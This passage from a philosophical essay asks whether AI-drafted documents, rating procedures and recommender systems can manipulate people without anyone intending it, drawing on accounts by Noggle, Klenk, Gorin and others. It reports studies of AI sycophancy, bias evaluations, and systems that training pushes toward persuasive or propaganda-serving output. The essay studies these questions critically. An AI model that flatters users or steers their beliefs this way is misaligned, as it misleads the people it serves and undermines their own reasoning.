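In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the path runs from the layout to the reader's agreement, to her rating, and back to the choice of layout. This matters even if nobody trains the drafting system on the ratings. Carroll and colleagues note that the outer loop of retraining and adjusting a system can itself push it towards manipulative strategies. If the developers had instead scored clarity with a formula that counts long words and sentences, A might still have persuaded more people, but only as a side effect,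 since agreement would not have affected the score.

The calculation also undermines the developers' excuse in the known version, that they keep A because it is clearer. On these figures, A's better rating comes entirely from the votes it changes, since A is no clearer to people who would accept the principle either way or to people who would reject it either way.

### Adaptation to each user

Many assistants store facts about a user and give them to the model along with her question. Even without further training, the model's answer can then lean towards what this profile suggests she believes, because the model produces an answer that suits the whole text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages they had designed to invite undue agreement, with and without a paragraph describing their fictional author. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97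 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

Describing a different person had little effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the description from the message. Real profiles may be patchier than the fictional ones, and the researchers do not treat their figures as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. However, memory does seem to have mattered in the GPT-4o episode. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the chatbot's new memory feature increased its sycophancy.

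Everyone on the panel reads the same layout. If the system instead chose an order for each member based on her profile, it might turn ten people who would have rejected the principle into supporters and ten others into opponents. The total would stay the same, so comparing totals would show no bias, even though the order had changed twenty votes.

### How one-sided current models are

Developers report that their models have become more balanced on contested political questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, in which a model grades answers for five kinds of bias. One of these is asymmetric coverage, which can occur even when every fact is correct. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses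 showed signs of political bias, but that is a share of all responses, few of which concern politics.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers to each pair have comparable depth and quality. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5.

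Other tests are less reassuring. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against paired subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, and had another model judge whether the two answers treated their subjects alike in framing, emphasis and tone. GPT-5.5 scored 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5, where 100 would mean no detectable asymmetry. When the same researchers ran the prompts from Anthropic's test, these models scored 90 and 91 per cent. A model can help both sides equally readily and still write about them differently. For example, it may mention that a speech was well received and end on its controversial claims, or give the same two facts in the opposite order.

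Some unevenness comes from differences in accuracy. *Polistemics* (2026) evaluated how well models inform people about political parties. Under ordinary conditions, scores for the German parties ranged from 94 to 99 per cent. When the relevant information was missing, a Qwen model scored 28 points lower on one party, Die Linke, than on the rest. The gaps between parties came mostly from how faithful the models were to their material and how well they conveyed uncertainty, and hardly at all from a lack of impartiality. Models also differ widely. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models legally equivalent conflicts between different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one of the countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs respectively, while no other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent.

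These scores depend on how researchers set up the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and that researchers usually rely on automated judges without checking them against human perceptions. The tests of one-sidedness examine texts rather than what readers come to believe. Both of the panel's layouts would probably do well on them, because each gives both sides the same arguments at the same length.

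Training can reduce the asymmetries that a judge detects. Phan and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-14B, for answers that were helpful and that a judge placed midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. With about 1,000 training prompts, its score for even framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, higher than that of any leading model they tested, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6 to 95.1. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the examples. If its left-leaning examples were more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would lie to the left, and the training would teach the model to treat that midpoint as balanced.

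## Accounts that look at the influencer's mind: intention, recklessness and indifference

Layout A may have won the clarity test because it persuades, but nobody in the panel case wanted it to persuade. Many philosophers would say that the developers therefore didn't manipulate anyone, because manipulation is something a person tries to do and, like lying, can't be done by accident. Others think that recklessness, an unconscious motive or indifference to people's reasons can be enough, even without a full intention.

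### Trying to lead someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes a manipulator as someone who adjusts another person's beliefs, desires and emotions as if they were levers. Ideally, a person's beliefs are true, and she attends to those that are relevant to her situation. Her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions fit the facts and make things stand out only as much as they matter. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals.

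The ideal of relevance means that a person can manipulate with true statements. In one of Noggle's examples, two dinner guests compete for the affection of a third. One mentions a new scientific finding to her rival because she knows he will talk about it at length and annoy the person they both want to impress. The finding is true, and the rival may be grateful to hear about it, but she acts manipulatively because she means to distract him from what she thinks matters that evening.

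People often disagree about what is relevant or how angry someone should be, so the definition has to say whose ideals count. Noggle chooses the influencer's own view of what is ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation like lying, since someone who says something false but believes it is not a liar. It also means people can always tell whether they are acting manipulatively, and Noggle sees little sense in forbidding something people cannot tell they are doing.

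As a result, a sincere influencer never manipulates, however mistaken he is. Noggle applies this to an advertiser who believes his own advertisements, a child who sulks because she really thinks her wishes matter more than other people's, and a racist who stirs up fears he considers justified. He adds that the sincere racist may be worse than one who only pretends. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard for what counts as a fault in someone's thinking, but he still requires the influencer to use non-rational means intentionally.

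Claudia Mills's 1995 account is narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a manipulator tries to change someone's beliefs and desires by knowingly offering "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound. Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. In a story he repeats, B. F. Skinner's students got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

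Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo's manipulator exploits the person's capacity to reason instead of bypassing it. This account partly fits the fifteen panel members whose votes depend on the layout. They weigh the arguments, but even if the principle is right, they accept it partly because of where its supporting arguments appear. However, nobody arranged the document to make them do so.

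### Outcomes and defects

An influencer can aim at an outcome, such as a yes vote, or at a defect in someone's reasoning, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first. Noggle and Renzo define manipulation as aiming at such a defect, but most manipulators seem to care only about the outcome.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat salad but has no wish for them to choose it for poor reasons, and he would presumably be just as pleased if they chose it after careful thought. Klenk still considers him manipulative, and no less so than a manager who did want pupils to choose for poor reasons. He concludes that aiming at a defect in how people choose cannot be what makes influence manipulative.

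Noggle or Renzo could reply that the defect is in the manager's means. His plan works because pupils take what is in front of them, and someone who intends an end usually intends the means he has chosen for it. The reply is convincing when the influencer knows how the method works. For example, a campaigner who wants the principle to pass might choose layout A because she has seen the 15-point gap. She intends the order to move people, and Renzo's definition seems to cover her.

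Noggle's definition might not count this as manipulation. The campaigner may believe that the supporting arguments deserve all the weight that readers give them under layout A. If so, she is trying to move readers towards what she thinks is ideal, which Noggle calls non-rational counselling. His example is describing starving children vividly so that someone gives their suffering the weight it deserves. That seems harmless, but it is hard to accept that a campaigner who rigs the order of a ratification document manipulates no one as long as she is sincere.

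Manipulation may also occur without any defect. Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment only because good arguments win votes, and both he and Klenk regard this as manipulation. However, the voters have accepted sound arguments for a sound policy, and their only complaint may be that the politician is insincere.

### Why accidents seem innocent

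The best argument for requiring intent is that without this requirement, accidents and the weather would count as manipulating people. If the panel met on a sunny afternoon, a few members might vote for the principle because the sunshine had put them in a generous mood. The weather would not have manipulated them, even though it changed their judgement without giving them a reason and they might never notice.

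The same point applies to influence from other people. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, imagines Daniel, who has been sober for three months. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires in a way that bypasses his reasoning but has not manipulated him. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, considers an Othello who comes to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful because of a bad dream, with no help from Iago. His belief would be just as false and the result just as tragic, but nobody would say he had been manipulated.

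If manipulation requires intent, none of these cases is manipulation. The requirement also explains why people resent a manipulator but not a change in the weather.

The examples show that a definition must exclude accidents, but it can do so without requiring intention. Pepp and co-authors suggest asking whether an influence exists partly because of the effect it has. The stranger's face doesn't look the way it does because of its effect on Daniel. But a website may make subscriptions hard to cancel because this keeps people paying, and that could explain the design even if no current employee has ever thought about it. So it matters whether layout A exists partly because of its effect, like the cancellation page, or not, like the sunshine.

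### Recklessness and hidden motives

Marcia Baron thinks that accounts like Noggle's require too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her view that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. On this view, a salesman who says whatever might close a sale can manipulate a customer without planning to confuse her, as long as he doesn't care whether he does. Baron adds that the manipulator may be unaware of his aim.

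Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. This looks like a manipulative way of making them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend to do so. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation must be conscious can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but would then have difficulty explaining how young children, or adults who manipulate out of habit, can be manipulative.

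Joan has a motive, though she is unaware of it. Her wish for attention explains the gifts, and if she gave equally lavish gifts to relatives who visited every week, there would be little reason to call her gifts manipulative. The example therefore supports counting influence with an unconscious aim as manipulation, but it does not show that people can manipulate with no aim at all.

In the panel case, by stipulation, nobody wanted the principle to pass. Real developers could not be so sure of their own motives. They commissioned the principle and might like to see it succeed, which could make a small advantage in clarity look decisive. They could ask themselves whether, if layout B had been clearer, they would have run more tests before accepting fifteen fewer votes for the principle. If so, clarity was not their only reason for keeping A.

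Recklessness usually involves disregarding a known risk. In the unchecked version, it never occurred to the developers that there might be an order effect, so they were at most negligent. In the known version, they knew about the effect. Baron's description would fit them fairly well if they also hoped for ratification. Without that hope, they were reckless but lacked the aim she requires. It would be odd if a faint hope that did not affect their choice could turn the same layout into manipulation, so the aim presumably has to play some part in the decision.

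### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk thinks philosophers should pay less attention to what manipulators intend and more to what they fail to care about. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) defines an action as manipulative when the influencer aims for someone to do, think or feel something through a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they may have for doing, thinking or feeling it. A typical manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons, though he need not consciously think this. Klenk compares him to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar tries to communicate something false.

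*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal when the purpose of revealing reasons does not explain the influencer's choice of means. Klenk calls this the indifference view. He originally used the word "carelessness", but it suggested laziness, and manipulators such as Iago plan with great care.

This version also allows influence to have a purpose that no one intends. Klenk excludes accidents by requiring *purposeful influence*, and he understands purpose in terms of function. For example, a video site's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. This function explains which video it offers next, regardless of whether the viewer has good reason to watch it, so the system's influence is manipulative whatever its engineers intended. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*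 (2024), Klenk grants that saying such a system wants people to stay is a metaphor, but he thinks the metaphor has a basis in what the system optimises for.

Critics can object that this definition includes far too much. Shops try to sell things without caring whether customers see good reasons to buy them, and parents get toddlers into their coats however they can. Klenk accepts that much of this is manipulation. He replies that manipulation is not bad by definition and is wrong only where the context calls for persuasion. Parents usually do nothing wrong by manipulating small children, but they should offer more reasons as the children grow up.

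The reply makes *manipulation* less of an accusation. If the word covers innocent shop displays, being manipulated does not by itself give the fifteen a complaint. They would also have to show that the developers owed them concern for their reasons. That should be easy in a ratification vote, since the point of asking a panel is to find out what people think after considering the arguments.

A more serious difficulty is Klenk's 2021 suggestion that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most could not even understand causation. If so, every influence any AI system has on people's views might be manipulative, including layout A, layout B and any other layout it could write. The word "manipulative" would then not help in choosing between them. The argument relied on a 2018 description of AI, and it is much less convincing for language models that can explain and criticise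 an argument. In his 2024 post, Klenk says a key challenge is to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

The indifference view is more attractive when the influencer is sincere but unsuccessful. Suppose an editor has no opinion about the principle and wants readers to appreciate the reasons on both sides. She puts the supporting arguments first because she thinks people cannot understand an objection before they know what it is an objection to. Her reason is sensible, but the order wins the principle fifteen extra votes. Under the 2021 definition, she has not manipulated anyone, because she neither aims for acceptance nor disregards whether her layout reveals reasons. The 2024 definition gives the same result, because her wish to reveal reasons explains her choice.

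*Interpersonal Manipulation* contains a stricter formula, under which influence is manipulative unless the method would in fact reveal reasons and the influencer would have chosen another method if it had not. Read literally, this makes the editor a manipulator if her layout fails to reveal reasons, despite her good intentions. That doesn't fit well with Klenk's view that manipulation consists in a lack of care, or with his remark in the same paper that someone who cares about the process but not the outcome does not seem manipulative, so the 2021 definition is better.

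It is also unclear whether her layout fails to reveal reasons, since every argument is on the page. According to Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it helps a person to act, think or feel as her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. If readers only need to be able to see each argument, both layouts pass regardless of the order effect. If readers must also give each argument its proper weight, nobody can apply the test without knowing what that weight is. Klenk acknowledges that the idea needs more work.

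### Whether the AI system is the steerer

If the developers were not trying to steer the panel, perhaps the AI system was. The simplest objection is that manipulation requires intentions and machines have none, so people who accuse an algorithm of manipulation must really mean the people behind it. Pepp and co-authors reply by imagining an Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest videos that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time. The algorithm learns to show everyone extreme right-wing propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because people who hate the videos find them as hard to turn off as people who like them. The engineer had no idea this would happen, so if anything has manipulated these viewers, it does not seem to be the engineer.

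As a compromise, Sven Nyholm proposes saying that such technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar compromise to Pepp and co-authors, in which machines manipulate in a looser sense than people do. In their Cardiff University post, they go further and say that algorithms can literally manipulate people. They count a feature as manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the feature is there.

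This is partly a dispute about words. Nyholm and Pepp could agree on everything the Instagram algorithm does and on how much harm it causes. The choice of word matters more when a rule depends on it, such as one that makes consent invalid if it results from manipulation.

Klenk and Pepp explain how machines can manipulate without intentions. A bolder view is that machines do have intentions, in a functional sense. On this view, a system intends an outcome if it chooses actions because they lead to that outcome, and would choose differently if another action led to it more reliably. A recommender that changes its suggestions whenever a user's tastes change would intend to keep her watching. It would not intend to distort her judgement, since it would show her calm documentaries if they held her attention equally well. The intention to keep her watching might satisfy the first part of Klenk's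 definition, but not Noggle's definition, which requires the system to have its own view of what the user should believe or feel.

By this test, the system that drafted the panel's document probably had no intention about the vote, because it would have written the same two layouts if order had made no difference to readers. A system instructed to get the principle ratified would have one, because it would revise any draft that seemed likely to lose. The Habermas Machine is a less obvious case. It selects group statements to win endorsement, and it may do so simply by finding words for what the members already think. But if a vague statement won more support by hiding a disagreement, the system would select it for the same reason.

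The test that selected layout A matters more here than the system that wrote it. If readers who agree with the principle give higher clarity ratings, A wins partly because it produces agreement. Its effect on votes then helps explain why the panel is reading it. If an order effect counts as bypassing rational decision-making, which is disputed, A is manipulative on Pepp's account, although nobody intended or knew about the effect. If a readability formula had chosen A instead, the votes would be the same, but A's effect on them would be accidental, like the effect of the sunshine.

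If A is manipulative for this reason, the manipulator is a testing procedure, not the AI system, which wrote both layouts. The system would be a better candidate if it had learned to put supporting arguments first because raters gave higher scores to answers that persuaded them.

### A bias that someone knows about and keeps

The developers in the known version might argue that they had to put something first. Defenders of nudges make the same argument about a physician who has both a survival rate and a death rate to report.

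The example of Jones, who knocked his rival out of a crowded subway car, counters this argument. The physician has to start with one figure, but it need not be the one that will lead to the decision she wants. Thomas Douglas and Renzo have made similar arguments.

Jones, however, wanted to get rid of his rival, while the developers don't want the extra votes, so the example does not show that they manipulated the panel. It does show that they cannot defend layout A merely by pointing out that every document has an order. Before they ran the comparison, they could not have taken the gap into account. Afterwards, they could have told the panel about it, shown each member both layouts, or given A to a random half of the panel and B to the other half. Random halves would give an expected 30 + 22.5 = 52.5 acceptances. That is no more the true level of support than 60 or 45, but the result would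 no longer depend on a choice between layouts that the developers knew would affect it.

Whether keeping A counts as manipulation depends partly on the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it, which is also central to the doctrine of double effect. The developers foresee fifteen extra acceptances but would keep A without them. On a strict reading of Noggle or Renzo, they are therefore not manipulating anyone, though they may be doing something else wrong. If people intended whatever they knowingly caused, the developers would intend the extra acceptances, but a teacher who knows that her students will remember the last lecture best would also intend to make them overrate its topic, whichever topic she put there.

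The developers' silence may be harder to excuse than the layout. Noggle counts the intentional omission of relevant information as manipulative. One of his examples is a charity that collects money for a good cause without mentioning that a very high percentage goes to overheads, including large salaries. If the developers think panel members would want to know about the gap, and conceal it so that members won't question their first reaction, their silence would be manipulation on Noggle's account, even if choosing layout A was not. It would not be manipulation if they say nothing because they consider the gap a technical detail.

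### Verdicts on the three versions

The table shows whether, according to each account, the developers or the process that selected layout A manipulated the panel. It assumes that the developers had no conscious wish for the principle to pass or fail.

| Account | Unchecked | Known | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle | No | Only if they concealed the gap to keep members from considering it | No |
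| Mills | No | No, because they offered no bad reasons | No |
| Renzo | No | Only if foreseeing the effect counts as intending it | No |
| Baron | No | Only if an unconscious aim of ratification played a part | No |
| Manne | Only if a hidden wish for a yes explains the choice | Same condition | Same condition |
| Klenk, 2021 definition | No, because nobody aimed at acceptance | No, for the same reason | No |
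| Klenk, 2024 definition | Unclear | Probably, if the influence was purposeful | Probably not |
| Pepp and co-authors | Yes, if A won because it persuades and order effects bypass reasoning | Same conditions | Same conditions |

Klenk's 2024 definition is the hardest to apply because the choice of A has two possible explanations. The developers wanted a clear document, which suggests that they cared about revealing reasons. But the ratings may have favoured A because it won agreement, in which case the aim of revealing reasons does not fully explain the choice. In the missed version, the developers also tested for bias and would presumably have reconsidered A if they had found any, so concern for the readers' reasons did influence their choice. In the known version, they found the bias and it did not change their choice.

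Pepp and co-authors reach the same verdicts in every version because those verdicts depend on how A was selected, not on what the developers knew. A careful but unsuccessful check does not change how A was selected. They can therefore say that the panel was a victim of manipulation even though the developers were not manipulators.

Klenk also separates whether someone acts manipulatively from whether someone else has been manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way, and he thinks technology can bring this about without having intentions. The injustice can be minor. In the known version, the injustice might be that the developers denied the panel information it was entitled to. In the missed version, everyone took reasonable care, and it is hard to say what injustice could explain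 the fifteen votes.

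## Accounts that look at the person's reasoning: bypassed, hidden or misdirected

Pepp and co-authors count layout A as manipulative only if order effects bypass readers' reasoning. Philosophers have applied the word "bypass" to very different things, from subliminal messages to ordinary appeals to feeling, so the verdict on layout A depends on what the word means here. Accounts of this kind define manipulation by what happens to the person's reasoning, but many of the definitions also refer to the influencer's intent, with words such as "intentionally", "deliberately" or "attempt". Nobody in the panel case intended to affect the vote, so these definitions can cover it only if that word is removed, and what remains may no longer describe manipulation.

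### Influence that skips reasoning

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulation occurs only if an influencer intentionally bypasses or subverts another person's rational capacities. These are the capacities to revise one's beliefs logically, judge options by one's own values, and act on one's conclusions. In the literal sense, an influence bypasses these capacities if they play no part in what the person then does. In an example Gorin takes from Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into valuing hard work.

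Subliminal advertising would be a more familiar case of bypassing if a flashed message could make people buy a drink without deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the power of such techniques is almost certainly wildly exaggerated. It also points out that none of Irving's tactics would count as manipulation if manipulation required literally bypassing a person's reasoning. Tonya may feel guilty or frightened, but she still thinks about what to do.

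Layout A does not meet this standard either, because the panel members read the arguments, compare them and vote for reasons they could state. The definition therefore excludes A in all three versions, whether or not it mentions intention. Removing intention would only let in some odd cases, such as a blow to the head that changes someone's tastes. If Pepp and co-authors mean literal bypassing, A is not manipulative on their account, even if it won the clarity test because it persuades.

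### Hidden influence

A weaker idea is that manipulation escapes the person's notice. In an especially influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. The person is not conscious of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become conscious of it. This definition fits framing effects and misdirection well, but it fits nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure poorly because they are hard not to notice.

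Some philosophers reply that the influencer's intention has to be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield says they obscure their intentions and make them deniable. But a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it. The reply also makes the account useless for the panel case, because the developers had no intention about the vote that they could hide.

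The original definition is more promising. As quoted in the Stanford entry, it doesn't mention intention, although "imposing a hidden influence" suggests that someone imposes it, and the three philosophers elsewhere describe manipulation as intentional. Without a requirement of intention, layout A seems to count as manipulation in every version, because members can see which arguments come first but not how the order affects their own votes, even if the 15-point gap is announced.

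Alan Strudler's test gives a different result. He thinks it is manipulation if a chain of events changes someone's behaviour as desired only because she is unaware of that chain. Order effects may not depend on such ignorance. Philosophers who knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them, and warnings did not protect people from biased writing assistants. If the fifteen would have voted the same way after a warning, their ignorance did not cause their votes, and Strudler's condition would not be met even if a campaigner had chosen the layout on purpose.

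The main difficulty with dropping intention from the definition of manipulation is that so much influence is hidden. A member who votes yes because the sunshine has cheered her up may be unaware of the cause. We could restrict the definition to influences that people create, but then a badly lit hall could count as manipulating a jury. If an influence is hidden, a person could not correct for it, which is a reason to worry about her vote but does not show that anyone manipulated her.

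### Influence that is not rational

Perhaps influence can be manipulative even when the person notices it, as long as something other than reasons enters their deliberation. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions suggests such a view. The view doesn't mention intention, so it needs no change to cover cases where no one intends to steer. Layout A would count as manipulation in every version, because an argument's position is no reason to accept the principle.

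But much harmless influence would count too. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs can move smokers who already know the statistics. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. The panel's document might describe a day in the life of one child in 2126 and add no facts to those in a table of projected temperatures. Some readers may need such a description to take the child's welfare as seriously as they think they should.

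One could respond by treating appropriate feelings as part of reason. But as the Stanford entry observes, we would still need to know which appeals to feeling are manipulative, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Jason Hanna's suggestion is narrower, covering only the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. If "intentional" is dropped, the suggestion still doesn't cover the description of the child if that description helps readers think. Whether it covers layout A depends on whether the fifteen deliberate worse under A than they would have under B. The 15-point gap in votes doesn't show whether they do, because it would be the same either way.

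### Manipulation that works through reasoning

Gorin thinks manipulators can also succeed by engaging people's reason. In one of his examples, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He regularly cites Scripture to support his platform, though he is very sceptical about God and the truth of Scripture. Listeners infer that he is like them and vote for him. Jones has manipulated them, but he has not bypassed their rational capacities, because his plan works only if they draw that inference.

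A defender of the dominant view can say that Jones subverted those capacities instead, since better-informed voters would probably have chosen differently. Gorin accepts that this is the natural reply and tries several definitions of "subvert". In one, the influencer actively interferes by producing a state of mind that stops the person from reasoning properly. For example, officials frighten the public before proposing a security law that will really increase their own power.

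Defining manipulation as active interference leaves out influencers who exploit an existing weakness. In another of Gorin's cases, Ms Jackson is ninety, very ill and determined to have every treatment available. Her doctor considers one expensive treatment futile and has already decided not to give it. Instead of telling her so, he mentions only that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, and she decides it is too risky. He has used the framing effect to get a decision that her own values count against, without impairing her ability to reason.

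Gorin's next proposal covers Ms Jackson. Under this proposal, an influence subverts a person's rational capacities if it impedes their function of helping her achieve her ends. This does not require intention, so a doctor who innocently read out the only figure on his sheet would have impeded Ms Jackson's reasoning just as much, though few people would say he had manipulated her. Gorin does not have to call this second doctor a manipulator, because he offers the proposal only as something all manipulation might involve. If we want a definition that also covers accidents, we have to accept that the doctor manipulated her.

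Ms Jackson's case resembles the panel's less closely than it seems to. We can tell that the mortality figure misled her because we know what she wanted before she heard it. The fifteen panel members may have had no view about people a century from now. If a member's existing values support the principle, layout A helped her to follow them and layout B would have made that harder. Gorin describes a similar case, in which a doctor uses a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that fits her own considered judgement. The framing leads her to a choice that she could not reach through her impaired reasoning.

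In other cases, nothing seems to go wrong with the person's reasoning. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You had good reason to trust him and you formed true beliefs, but if you read about his plan in his diary, you could fairly conclude that he had been manipulating you. Gorin infers that manipulation need not bypass or subvert anyone's reason.

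In 2018 Gorin proposed that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". If we delete "deliberately", we have to decide what is supposed to track reasons. The would-be liar's victim does respond to reasons, and the failure is in why the would-be liar offers them. Unless the definition refers to his purpose, it can hardly explain what is wrong with his sound arguments.

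Jones's case holds up better when the intention is removed. Suppose an aide adds the biblical phrases because they sound good, and Jones reads them out without thinking about their effect. The voters still draw the same false conclusion about him. Their complaint is probably that he misled them, perhaps carelessly, rather than that he manipulated them.

On the version of Gorin's definition without "deliberately", the process that chose A in the panel case is a better candidate for manipulation than A's effect on any particular reader. The fifteen readers respond to position, but they may respond to reasons as well. If the supporting arguments had been terrible, many of these readers would presumably have voted no under A too. Position can change a close decision even when a reader is still tracking reasons. The clarity test tracks reasons less well, since it may reward persuasiveness however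 bad the arguments are.

The Stanford entry points out that "reasons" has several meanings, which is a further problem for all accounts of this sort. A panel member might have a moral reason to accept the principle but a prudential reason to reject it because it would raise her taxes. A layout that made her forget about her taxes would help her respond to the moral reason but interfere with her response to the prudential one.

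### Too much attention as a mistake

Noggle has developed his view that manipulators try to make people fall short of certain ideals into a broader theory. He defends it in a 2025 book and discusses its main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026). In this theory, manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or misplaced guilt, or an *akratic* choice, meaning one the person makes against her own better judgement. Noggle uses akratic choices to explain nagging. A parent who finally buys the phone may have no false beliefs, but gives in to pressure while still thinking the purchase is a bad idea. Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works in this way.

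Nobody puts pressure on the panel, so any mistake must be of the first kind. The fifteen need not believe anything false, but Noggle also counts it as a fault to pay too much attention to something less relevant to one's choice. If a reader remembers the opening argument but barely notices an equally relevant objection on the last page, her attention seems out of proportion to their relevance.

It is harder to show that this happens under A in particular. Suppose each reader has exactly one correct way to divide her attention, and order works by changing how she divides it. Then each of the fifteen makes a mistake under at least one of the two layouts, and may well make one under both. But this does not establish that she makes one under A.

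The supposition is also doubtful. Nobody thinks a careful reader has to give each argument an exact percentage of her attention. Suppose any share between 45 and 55 per cent for the supporting side is reasonable, and one member accepts the principle if that side gets more than half. If layout A leads her to give it 52 per cent and layout B 48, she reaches opposite conclusions without making a mistake under either. If many members are close to the halfway point, small and reasonable differences in attention could produce a large gap in votes, so the 15-point gap is not evidence of fifteen serious errors.

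A member might still think she had made a mistake by her own standards. If she could learn that she was one of the fifteen, she would probably say that the position of an argument should not have decided her vote. That is a plausible use of "mistake", though it concerns what decided her vote and not whether she gave too much attention to anything.

The Stanford entry summarises the theory as being about influence that operates by inducing a mistake, while Noggle himself has described manipulation as an *attempt* to get someone to make one. In 1996, Noggle judged mistakes by what the influencer considered ideal for the other person. If nobody is attempting anything, there may be no such view to use, and we then need an objective standard or the reader's own. Without the attempt, the theory also covers mistakes induced by a smudged page or a misprint.

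Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation does not explicitly require intention. On her account, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's self-interest. But the self-interest condition fits the panel badly, because members are voting on other people's welfare and how they vote may not affect their own interests.

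Cohen doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions will work. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble clear examples to varying degrees. The relevant features include an intention to operate someone like a mechanism, exploiting her psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, and departing from what people expect in the situation. Layout A lacks transparency and perhaps exploits psychological weaknesses. But the intention is absent, and the layout doesn't depart from expectations, since people expect a document to begin somewhere. On this view it is at most a marginal case, though the known version is somewhat closer to the clear ones because the developers kept quiet about the gap.

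### Whether sensitivity to order is a fault

Several of these verdicts assume that people reason badly if order affects their conclusions. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, reject a well-known argument that relies on this assumption. According to this argument, judgements about thought experiments are unreliable because the order of presentation influences them. Horne and Livengood object that the argument conflates two kinds of order effect.

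In an *updating effect*, a person's answer depends on what she has seen so far. For example, someone who rates Switch after reading Push has read one more case than someone who starts with Switch. In a *genuine ordering effect*, everyone has seen all the material before answering, and the answers still depend on the order in which they saw it.

If the argument concerns updating effects, experiments support its claim about thought experiments well, since most of these studies collect a rating after each case. But its general principle is then false, because a doctor who looks at an X-ray after hearing about the patient's fall may rightly see it differently from one who looks at it before hearing about the fall. Horne and Livengood claim only that an updating effect is not in itself a reason to distrust a judgement, not that judgements with updating effects are reliable.

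If the argument concerns genuine ordering effects, the principle is more plausible, but the evidence is weak. The principle would also require us to distrust far too much. People remember the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. Their estimates of how long two sounds last can depend on which they heard first, jurors' verdicts can depend on the order of the testimony, and the order of the premises affects how easily people draw a logical conclusion. Anyone who distrusts every faculty that order affects must distrust memory, perception, testimony and deliberation, including the deliberation behind that distrust.

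Later work on *counterfactual* reasoning, or reasoning about how things might have gone differently, fits this pattern. When people imagine that an event had not happened, they sometimes also imagine that its causes had been different. *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* starts from the finding that the order of the questions affects whether they do so. It compares computational models, and the one that best explains people's answers produces systematic order effects. Imagining alternatives is an ordinary part of working out what caused something, and nobody proposes that people stop doing it.

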